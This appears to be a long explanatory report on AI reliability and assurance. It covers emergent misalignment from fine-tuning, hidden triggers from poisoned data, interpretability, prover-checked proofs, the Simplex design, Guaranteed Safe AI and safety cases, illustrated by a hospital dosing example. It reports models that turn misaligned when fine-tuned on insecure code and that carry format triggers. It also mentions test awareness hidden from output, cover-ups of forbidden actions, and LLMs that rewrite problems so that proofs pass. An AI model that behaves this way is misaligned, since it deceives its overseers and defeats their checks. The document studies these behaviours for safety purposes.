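Training can also produce behaviour that is in neither the specification nor the examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on coding tasks in which the assistant's code always had security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

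The misalignment appeared in 20% of answers to eight questions that the researchers had selected because they gave interesting results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives a rate of 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. A model trained on secure code did not show the effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) mentions a pre-publication survey in which experts found the result highly unexpected.

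Later work confirmed the effect but showed that it is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned in both runs than copies trained on secure code. Training on reckless medical advice produced misalignment in all 12. This is less surprising because the test asked about harm and safety, which are close to the subject of that training data.

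The form of the examples matters as well as their content. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the substance the same. Models trained on the code versions were less misaligned, with an average drop of 52.5%.

Li and colleagues also found a way to predict which prompts would lead to harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, they ran 822 test prompts through each model and measured how far its internal activity was from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the more distant prompts produced less harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. This probably overstates how well the method predicts a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer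 that gave the best correlation. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also reports that activity before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards. The new behaviour seems to depend on what the model had already learned as well as on the new examples.

Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by stopping training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model as it trained on insecure code. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, they found a copy that had learned at least 90% of the task and was not yet significantly misaligned. This never worked for models trained on medical advice, which became misaligned much earlier in training.

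Other remedies may only hide the problem. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. On the usual questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When it was instructed to write its answer as a Python string, a format resembling the coding tasks, 22.3% were. In another experiment, a fifth of the training recipes contained poison, and the poisoned recipes were all for fish. None of the model's answers to someone bored on a road trip were misaligned, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were. Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations did not remove this kind of trigger from models trained on insecure code.

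An apparent fix for misalignment can also depend on accidental features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) report that a misaligned model seemed to recover after just 40 examples of good financial advice, and that later bad advice did not make it misaligned again. However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the recovered model again.

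All of these researchers deliberately trained models on bad examples, so we can't use their rates to estimate how often ordinary fine-tuning goes wrong. A hospital's records will contain some bad decisions but shouldn't contain only bad ones. Still, Dubiński and colleagues found conditional misalignment when only 5% of the training data was insecure code. A hospital that fine-tunes a model should therefore test it in the formats its records use, including on questions unrelated to drug D.

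### What researchers can see inside a network

Whitby's claim that we can't know how a network works is less true than it was in 1996. Researchers can now find parts of a network that contribute to a behaviour and change them. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) made three misaligned versions of a small language model by training it on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. They then ranked each version's attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text, by how much they pushed the model's activity in a misaligned direction. The same three heads were among the top five in every version.

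Haseeb and Tahir next replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This is good evidence that the heads matter, although the test used only nine prompts and a good deal of misalignment remained. The finding may not extend to other kinds of training data, since all three versions learned from advice. Li and colleagues tried to repair a model trained on bad medical advice by removing a "misalignment direction", a pattern of internal activity associated with misaligned answers. Removing a direction derived from the model itself reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5%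 to 1.3%, but removing one derived from a model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%.

Single neurons, the individual units of a network, may also be more readable than researchers had assumed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by which texts activated them and what they added to the output. These neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. These results narrow the gap in readability between rules and neurons, but researchers infer a neuron's meaning from examples and can get it wrong, whereas the meaning of "allergic" in rule 2 is there from the start.

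Another approach translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One turns a list of activity values into a written description, and the other tries to recover the values from the description. Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The training rewards accurate recovery of the values but does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

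The laboratories have meanwhile scaled back their attempts to explain networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems. Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. It had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026).

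Lindsey gives two reasons why internal inspection is more urgent. Claude models have become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Developers also need to investigate incidents in which models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. A hospital could use a tool that inspects internal activity to look for cases where a network detects an allergy and recommends drug D anyway. If the tool found none, that would be weaker evidence than finding none in a search through every path of a decision tree, because the tool could have missed a case.

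## Does checking a neural network's output with a prover make the whole system reliable?

Checking a neural network's output with a prover makes only the checked part of the system reliable. If the network proposes a proof and a sound checker accepts it, the conclusion follows from the premises, however the network found the proof. But the original question must first be translated into formal statements, in many systems by a second network, and the checker can't verify that those statements match what the person meant.

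### Why nobody has to trust the proposer

Checking a neural network's output with a prover works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. A puzzle with a thousand yes-or-no variables might take a very long time to solve, but anyone can test a proposed solution by going through the conditions one at a time. A language model might need hundreds of attempts to find a proof, and a kernel can check each one. Users don't have to trust the model, just as they don't have to trust Lean's tactics. If the model fails to find a proof, the system gives no answer.

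A sound checker also makes guessing worthwhile. If one proposal in 100 is right, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of including a right one, and the checker rejects the wrong ones. But if one proposal in 1,000 is wrong and still passes, the system accepts ten right proposals for every wrong one, so one accepted answer in eleven is wrong.

A prover can accept a wrong answer because of a bug in its kernel, like those that let Lean accept false theorems, but it can also do so when the kernel works perfectly. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026) describes language models that rewrite a problem into one that is easier to prove, without showing that the two are equivalent. The kernel then correctly accepts the proof, but the proof does not settle the original problem.

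### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The clearest success so far is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This 1999 hypothesis was that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest problems with n variables. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic found faster algorithms in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on October 16 with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens (pieces of text). Both companies published Lean proofs, so the result could be checked without trusting a model.

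Lean confirmed the theorems in the companies' files, which left the question of whether those theorems were the ones in the papers. OpenAI's differed slightly:

| | Running time |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's paper | 2^O(n log log n / √log n) |
| OpenAI's Lean proof | 2^O(n (log log n)² / √log n) |

The second bound is weaker, but it still refutes the hypothesis because the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound.

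Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) describes another difference. Both Lean proofs counted steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers gave running times for a model of an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, who was independently replicating the proofs, pointed this out on the day of the announcement. Eleven days later, Toledo reported machine checks that closed the gap, although some connecting steps were still in prose. Anthropic had kept its formal statement short so that people could compare it with the paper.

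Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that two other researchers, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, posted simpler proofs within days. These proofs give people reasons to believe the result that don't depend on either company's files.

The theorem describes how the running time grows, and it guarantees no speedup on problems of practical size. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses, which is far more than any computer could store. The theorem therefore won't make a solver that checks the dosing rules any faster.

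### Who writes the formal statement

Comparing a formal statement with the original is easier when someone other than the proof's author wrote the formal statement first. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) notes that Mathlib contained a reviewed definition of the Riemann hypothesis before the proof existed, so the proof's author could not have adjusted the definition to make the proof easier.

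Readers should be more careful with theorems that come with their own formal statements. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a passage from the post about 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code. According to the passage, the code in about 38 cases, or 13%, did not state the main theorem of the paper. One paper claimed to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code was a corollary from the paper, not the conjecture. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but someone who saw only "comes with Lean code" might easily have assumed it did.

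Developers can make this comparison easier. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release that includes an index of its twelve main formal statements and the axioms they depend on. To check the translation, a reader can read those twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

### Patient A goes through the pipeline

Suppose the hospital connects a language model to a prover that holds the repaired dosing rules. A doctor types: "Patient A has a chest infection. She came up in hives when she had D last year. Should she get it now?" The system answers in three steps:

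1. The language model translates the message into formal facts.
2. The prover tries to derive GetsD(A) or ¬GetsD(A) from those facts and the rules.
3. The language model turns the result into a sentence for the doctor.

If the model recognises hives as a sign of an allergy, it records Allergic(A) and the prover derives that patient A does not get D. If it records nothing about allergies, the prover can derive neither answer, as with a blank allergy field. But suppose the model has learned from records in which doctors always wrote the word "allergy" when there was one. The word is missing here, so the model records:

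- Infected(A)
- ¬Allergic(A)

The prover correctly derives GetsD(A), and the doctor reads that a formal check has confirmed the recommendation. The patient might have been safer without the prover, if the doctor would otherwise have reread the notes.

The model could also mistranslate a rule. "Only infected patients get D" means GetsD(x) → Infected(x). If the model reverses the arrow, the rule becomes Infected(x) → GetsD(x), which requires the drug for every infected patient, including the allergic ones. In the third step, the model might report that the rules forbid giving a patient D when the prover has only failed to derive that the patient gets it.

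The hospital can reduce these risks by showing the doctor the recorded facts ("Infected: yes. Allergic to D: no.") before the prover uses them. It can also take the allergy status from a field in the patient's record, as with the constraint layers described earlier, so no model has to translate it.

### How often do translations fail?

Translation error is hard to measure because the reference translations researchers compare against also contain mistakes. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark that tests whether models can write Lean programs and prove them correct. Each of its 161 entries includes a reference specification, which serves as the right answer. They found arguably erroneous specifications in 80 entries. This suggests that people can't assume a specification is right just because it appears in a published benchmark, though the figure isn't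 the error rate of any model that translates questions.

Sometimes no single translation is right. Sosso and colleagues found that CLEVER's scoring, which checks for equivalence with the reference, failed when a model used a different but defensible reading of the task. For example, "Infected patients get D within an hour" could mean an hour from admission or an hour from diagnosis. A prover can work with either reading, but it can't determine which one to use.

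*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this problem has no general solution. It shows that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in a precise sense, harder than the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. But that result applies to the worst case, and a hospital can ask whoever wrote the rule what they meant, which an algorithm working only from a fixed text cannot do.

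Their main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". According to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 AI agents working under OpenAI's mathematicians found the result, and Lean checked it. Bastounis and colleagues report that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. This matters for whether the written argument is valid, but a Lean proof doesn't have to follow the written argument to establish the theorem, as long as the formal statement is faithful.

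In the hospital, too, a model could write a convincing explanation unrelated to the prover's derivation. The recommendation would still follow from the recorded facts, but a doctor could not use the explanation to judge whether those facts were right.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon has sold a service of this kind since 2025. A customer uploads a document such as a refund policy, and a language model turns it into variables and logical rules for the customer to review. When a chatbot later answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into logic, and a solver checks them against the rules. It reports whether the rules entail the answer, contradict it or do neither. The service can translate the same text several times and report an ambiguity if the translations differ in meaning.

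This comparison catches only mistakes that differ between translations. Several models might well make the same mistake about the doctor's hives, just as programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust*, Cook, a scientist and vice president at Amazon, puts the service's accuracy at "up to 99%" but doesn't define accuracy or describe the test. A 2025 paper on the underlying method, also from Amazon, the service's vendor, is more specific. It reports soundness above 99%, meaning that the method almost never certified an answer that did not follow from the policy.

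The definition makes a large difference. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. If the service approves 1% of the wrong answers, it approves about one wrong answer per 2,000 chatbot answers. If instead 1% of all its verdicts are mistaken, it makes ten mistakes per 1,000 answers, all of which could be approvals of wrong answers. Customers also need to know how many correct answers the service fails to approve, because it could avoid approving wrong answers by approving nothing.

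Cook says that two of the biggest challenges in this work are translating into logic and people disagreeing about what their rules mean. He says that complex rules often contain subtle contradictions that nobody notices until a group tries to agree on an interpretation, as Amazon found with its own access policies.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Developers can skip the translation from English if they already have a precise test of acceptable behaviour. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the proofs as a response to AI models that can easily find and exploit bugs.

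The specifications came from fuzz tests, which feed a library large amounts of random data to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted existing tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure. A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of these inputs, since their number has more than 150 million digits.

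The proofs are written in the language of the Rocq proof assistant and total about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. Nobody could read them all, but Rocq's kernel can check them. During the work, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of these bugs, in the XML-reading library libexpat, let certain inputs overwrite memory.

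EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists limits on the claim that 123 libraries are secure. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests feed in data. They show that a program will exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They don't cover code that the tests never reach or faults in a real processor. They also don't show that the output is right, so a library with such a proof could still decode a picture incorrectly. A dosing program with the same guarantee would never crash on patient A's record but might still recommend the drug.

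Claude proved a stronger result about one program, the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software. According to OpenNET, the proof shows that the code follows the published standard for zlib data. Such proofs require a written standard, which many programs don't have.

### What fuzzing found in lean-zip

Lean-zip is the verified compression program in which kirancodes found the Lean runtime error mentioned earlier. Ten AI agents wrote it and its proofs. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original data. This would also be true of a program that stored the data without making it smaller.

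To test the program, kirancodes removed the proofs and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then told a Claude agent to look for faults. The agent ran the program about 105 million times on generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, which is impressive because older compression software has had many. It found two faults outside the verified code, and a 156-byte file could trigger either one.

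The denial-of-service fault was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives. An archive's header gives the size of the compressed data that follows, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without comparing the number with the size of the file. A tiny file whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. The developers had proved theorems about compression and decompression but none about opening archives, so this code had no specification to violate.

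The memory fault was in the Lean runtime, which reserved n + 24 bytes whenever a program needed to store n bytes. Numbers on a 64-bit computer go up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and then start again from zero. A request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes therefore reserved only 23, and the program could write far past the end of that space. A proof about lean-zip's own code could not rule this out, because the proof assumed that the runtime worked.

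Neither fault contradicts the theorem, but a user who heard only that the program was "verified" would probably expect it to handle a bad file safely. Kirancodes compares lean-zip with CompCert, a verified compiler in which an earlier fuzzing study found faults only in the unverified parts. The comparison is encouraging for verification, but attackers can also use it to decide which parts to target.

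### Overriding a learned controller

The checks described so far examine an answer or a program before anyone uses it, but a system that acts continuously, such as an infusion pump controller, needs a check on each action. The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller that performs well but may be wrong with a simple backup that engineers can verify. A switch hands control to the backup before the complex controller can cause harm.

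Suppose a neural network chooses the size of each hourly dose of D an hour in advance. The drug is safe as long as the patient never has more than 10 mg in their body, and the engineers assume that the body removes at least 20% each hour. The switch predicts the highest possible level after the next dose:

highest level = 0.8 × current level + proposed dose

If this is more than 10 mg, the backup skips the dose. A patient with 6 mg and a proposed dose of 5 mg would reach at most 0.8 × 6 + 5 = 9.8 mg, so the switch allows the dose.

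The engineers can now prove that the level never exceeds 10 mg. It starts below the limit, an approved dose keeps it there, and skipping a dose can only lower it. The proof doesn't depend on the neural network, so it would still hold if someone replaced the network with a random number generator.

The result does depend on the patient removing 20% of the drug an hour. If patient B has kidney disease and removes only 5%, the same dose takes the level to 0.95 × 6 + 5 = 10.7 mg. This is an overdose, even though the switch worked as designed.

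A second monitor can check the model's predictions against measurements. According to the model, patient B's level just before the dose should be at most 4.8 mg, but a blood test would show 5.7 mg, so the monitor could cancel the dose. ModelPlex, a technique that Platzer lists among successful combinations of proof and learning, generates such monitors from a verified model. The measurements must be accurate and arrive in time, so a blood test that takes two hours would be too late to stop this dose.

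The backup also has to be safe. Skipping doses prevents an overdose but may leave a serious infection untreated. If the specification also set a minimum level, the switch would have to act while some dose could still satisfy both limits. For some patients, there might be no such dose.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, uses the same idea, called shielding. A shield removes unsafe actions from the program's options or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, both during and after training. Platzer explains that only running and observing a learned controller can give statistical guarantees at most, even for fairly well-behaved systems. A shield can provide a proof, but it needs an explicit model of the surroundings, which ordinary reinforcement learning does without.

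Cook recommends something similar for AI agents that handle money. Designers would specify limits on what each agent may do, enforce them with software outside the agents, and then prove that the agents together can't cause certain bad outcomes. These limits are easiest to define where every action goes through a computer system, as bank transfers do.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed extending this approach to advanced AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for three components:

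- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, including what is uncertain;
- a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The infusion pump has all three: the assumption about how quickly the body removes D, the 10 mg limit and the proof about the switch. The proposal's supporters want this kind of assurance for far more capable systems, because they doubt that testing can reveal how such a system will behave in untested situations.

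Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay that proofs apply to symbols, and the most worrying dangers involve things too complicated to model accurately, such as human bodies and societies. Even with a perfect model, he argued, people could not measure the starting conditions precisely enough to predict the outcome. Harm is also hard to define. "The patient never has more than 10 mg of D" is a usable specification, but "the patient comes to no harm" would require a theory of everything that can go wrong with a patient. A system could satisfy a long list of specific limits and still cause harm that nobody had anticipated.

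Supporters reply that a world model can allow for a range of possibilities, and the verifier can show that the probability of harm stays below some limit instead of proving that harm is impossible. Bengio and colleagues worked out a version of this in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their checker blocks an action if any theory of the world that is plausible given the data makes harm too likely. A pump that treated both 20% and 5% as plausible removal rates would have blocked patient B's dose. The guarantee fails if the checker doesn't include the true theory, and a more cautious checker will block a larger number of useful actions.

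Another reply is that engineers don't need to specify all harm. They can start with a restricted task and a few outcomes that everyone wants to avoid, as they already do for aircraft and power stations. This seems right for the pump, but it answers only part of Dickson's objection. The supporters' larger aim is to control systems that can act in many ways, and the list of outcomes to exclude grows with the number of things a system can do. The pump's world model would not cover a general assistant that could persuade a nurse to change the pump's settings.

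The supporters' largest project is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It aims to build a "gatekeeper" that checks the actions of other AI systems against a world model and a specification, with early applications in areas such as power grids. Progress on the world model, the specification and the verifier has been uneven. The 123 libraries show that AI can now write proofs on a scale that would have been impractical in 2024, which strengthens the case for the verifier. Those proofs used a formal model of a RISC-V processor and specifications derived from existing tests. Nothing comparable seems to exist for a general-purpose agent that deals with people, because nobody has an equally reliable model of patients and nurses.

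## How do designers argue that each kind of system will behave as predicted?

Designers usually present their argument as a safety case, which divides a broad claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. For a theorem prover or a small rule base, the evidence can be a proof that covers every input. For an inductive learner it is usually a record of test results, and for a neural network it is a mixture of the two. Developers of the most capable language models now write similar documents, but outside reviewers have accepted their conclusions mainly because the models did not yet seem able to cause a catastrophe.

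### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety cases are older than frontier AI, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces them to safety-critical industries. In Britain, for example, operators of offshore oil platforms have had to write them since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people.

A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "D is never given to an allergic patient". Evidence is something a reader can inspect, such as a proof or a test record. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For the dosing program, it might begin by dividing the claim into three:

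1. Every allergic patient's record lists the allergy.
2. The program never recommends D when the record lists an allergy.
3. Nobody gives D unless the program has recommended it.

If all three are true, the main claim follows. Only claim 2 is about the program. To support claim 1, the hospital could interview a sample of patients and compare their answers with their records. To support claim 3, it could show that the drug cabinet opens only after a recommendation.

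The hospital can't justify the word "never", because interviews with a sample can't show that every record is right. Suppose the hospital estimates from the interviews that 2% of allergic patients are wrongly recorded as having "no allergy". Even a perfect program would then recommend D for one in 50 infected patients with the allergy. The hospital has to add another safeguard or make a weaker claim.

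### How a reviewer attacks a case

A reviewer looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the case. One kind is a counterexample to the claim, such as a record showing that patient A got D last Tuesday. Another is a fault in the evidence, such as test results from an old version of the program. Sound evidence can also fail to support the claim, as when none of the test patients had an allergy.

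METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' risk assessments, found several defeaters in Anthropic's February 2026 report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey about how people used the model. METR noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the survey was too small, and its answer options too coarse, to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic's argument also considered only full automation, although AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it.

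METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, but by then it had its own test results, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field. A successful attack on a case shows that the case doesn't establish its claim, but the claim may still be true.

### Four cases for the same rule

Claim 2 needs a different argument for each kind of system.

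Suppose engineers have put the repaired dosing rules into Lean, proved that the program never recommends D for a record that lists an allergy, and rechecked the proof with several kernels. A reviewer would probably examine the rest of the trusted base rather than the proof. For example, the hospital's database might store allergies as a list of drug names, while the proof is about a single yes-or-no field. The code that converts the list to that field might turn "penicillins" into "no" because it doesn't recognise D as a penicillin.

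For the production rules, a program can follow every firing order from every possible record. The revised rules start from three facts that may be present or absent, "infected", "allergic" and "no allergy", so there are eight possible records. If a record contains all three facts, the system recommends D, clears it and dispenses it, even though the record also lists an allergy. The property proved earlier still holds, because the record contains "no allergy". The designers can fix this with a single allergy field that accepts only "yes", "no" or "unknown". That leaves six possible records, and no firing order gives D to a patient whose allergy field is "yes".

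If the program is a learned ensemble too large for a solver to check, the designers have to rely on statistics. Passing the 3,000 tests on infected, allergic patients described earlier would still allow up to one failure in a thousand, so the designers can't claim "never". In a health service that treats 500 such patients a year, that rate would mean one failure every two years. The designers may also struggle to find enough patients, because if one in 10,000 is both infected and allergic, they need the records of about 30 million people. Invented records would not be a random sample of real patients. For a single decision tree, the designers should instead search its paths to prove the claim.

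The case for a neural network is strongest when the network doesn't make the final decision. Suppose a language model reads the whole record and recommends a treatment, but a short conventional program, the guard, removes D unless the allergy field contains "no". The engineers can prove that the guard works. The network also looks for signs of an allergy in the nurses' notes, and the guard removes D if the network finds any. Suppose the field is wrong for 2% of allergic patients, the notes mention a reaction in every such case, and the network misses 5% of those reactions. The system then fails to protect 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 of allergic patients, or one in a thousand. The engineers would need to test the network on 59 random cases of this kind without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it misses at most 5%.

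| System | Evidence and argument | Main assumption | Likeliest way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover | Deduction from a checked proof about every record | The formal record matches the hospital's data | A conversion loses the allergy |
| Production rules | Exhaustive analysis of all six records and every firing order | The rules and the rule engine stay the same | Someone adds a rule and doesn't repeat the analysis |
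| Inductive learner | Statistical inference from about 3,000 clean tests | Future patients resemble the tested ones | The program moves to a different population |
| Neural network with a guard | A proof about the guard, plus tests of how the network reads notes | Every recommendation passes through the guard, and future notes resemble the tested ones | The field is wrong and the network misses the reaction in the notes |

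The proof gives the strongest support for claim 2, but it does not protect patients whose field is wrong. If the hospital used the prover alone, one in 50 allergic patients would be unprotected, compared with one in 1,000 if it used the guarded network. An unproven component can therefore make a system safer, as long as it can only add reasons to withhold the drug.

### Minimum and desired competence

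The guarded network divides the work in a way that Rushby proposed for AI software in 1988. He separated service requirements from competency requirements. Service requirements, such as accepting the right kind of input, apply to any software. Competency requirements concern skill at a task that used to need a human expert. He then divided competency into desired competence, which is how well the system should normally perform, and minimum competence, which is the level below which it must never fall.

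For the dosing program, the minimum would include never recommending D to a patient with a listed allergy and never exceeding the maximum dose. These requirements are short and precise, so engineers can try to prove that the program meets them. The desired competence might be to choose the same treatment as an infection specialist in most cases. Nobody can write that as a formula, and Rushby discussed how to measure it against human experts instead. The evaluators have to choose a gold standard, hide from the judges which advice came from the program, and set a realistic target. If two specialists agree in only 85% of cases, it makes little sense to demand that the program agree with one of them in 95%.

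The separation helps most when a system is skilled but hard to understand, because engineers can show that it never picks a forbidden treatment without explaining how it picks one. It doesn't help if checking the minimum requires expert judgement. For example, "Never give advice that a competent doctor would consider reckless" is a reasonable minimum, but checking it is as hard as checking the desired competence.

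### Trusting the component or guarding it

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes two ways to argue that a system containing machine learning is safe. In the "trustworthiness perspective", engineers train, test and restrict the learned component until they can claim that it behaves well. In the "dependability perspective", they assume as little as possible about that component and surround it with simpler systems that they can verify.

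Testing alone can't show that failures in a critical system are rare enough, so engineers also rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, what could go wrong and how the design prevents it. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at its behaviour by experiment on a limited set of examples. They therefore favour the dependability perspective, and compare their approach to one that engineers already use for bought-in software of uncertain quality. They also call proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative.

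The main difficulty is that a guard needs enough information about the world to detect danger. A guard for a self-driving car must detect other vehicles, which itself takes machine learning. The dosing guard has the same problem once it relies on a network to read the notes. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving each guard that uses some machine learning a simpler or different guard of its own, until the last one is conventional software. The hospital could add a keyword search that sends any record containing "hives", "rash" or "reaction" to a pharmacist. This would produce many false alarms, but it would probably catch some cases the network misses.

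They accept that most systems need both perspectives, and that designers can choose a point between them by deciding how much to rely on the learned component. For rule 2, it seems right not to rely on the network at all, since a guard can easily enforce the rule. For rule 1, a guard can stop a bad recommendation but can't supply a good one, so the hospital has to rely on the network, or a doctor, to notice that a patient is infected.

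Guards also can't prevent failures in which every component meets its requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a hazard analysis of a prescription-drug monitoring system based on machine learning, in which Jatho and colleagues found hazards that came from the people and institutions around the software. In the dosing example, a hurried nurse might learn that the program flags problems less often when the notes are short, and start leaving details out.

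### What standards ask of learned components

Safety standards for learned components mostly regulate how engineers develop and test them, because a proof isn't expected. AMLAS, a method that Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, divides the work into six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the component, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage comes with a template for the matching part of the safety case.

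The data stage of AMLAS could have saved patient A. In this stage, the team checks whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced for the intended use. A team that listed the kinds of patients the program would handle, and counted the records of each, would find no patients who were both infected and allergic. But this works only if someone decides to list "infected and allergic" as a kind of patient.

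In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, which adapts existing vehicle safety rules to AI components. It calls for manufacturers to provide an assurance argument, set safety requirements, check their data, and monitor the system once the car is on the road. The document is a publicly available specification (PAS), which is provisional and must be reviewed within three years, so ISO has until the end of 2027 to extend, replace or withdraw it.

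The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has moved more slowly towards binding rules. Its 2024 concept paper covers AI that assists a pilot or works in a team with one. In it, EASA asks developers for "learning assurance", meaning planned steps to find and correct errors in the data and the training, and assumes that the model stops learning before approval. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposal for formal specifications on trustworthy AI and invited comments into 2026.

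All of these documents start from a component with a defined job, such as detecting pedestrians or reading an allergy from a note. Users keep finding new jobs for a general-purpose model, so its developers can't list them all and have to argue instead about the harm the model might do.

### Arguments about frontier models

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments that developers might make about advanced AI into four types:

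- **Inability:** the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control:** the model might be able to, but safeguards around it would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model would behave well even if nothing stopped it from doing harm.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the model to be safe.

Control arguments resemble Bloomfield and Rushby's dependability perspective. The dosing example has no close counterpart to an inability argument, because a program that couldn't recommend D would be useless to the hospital.

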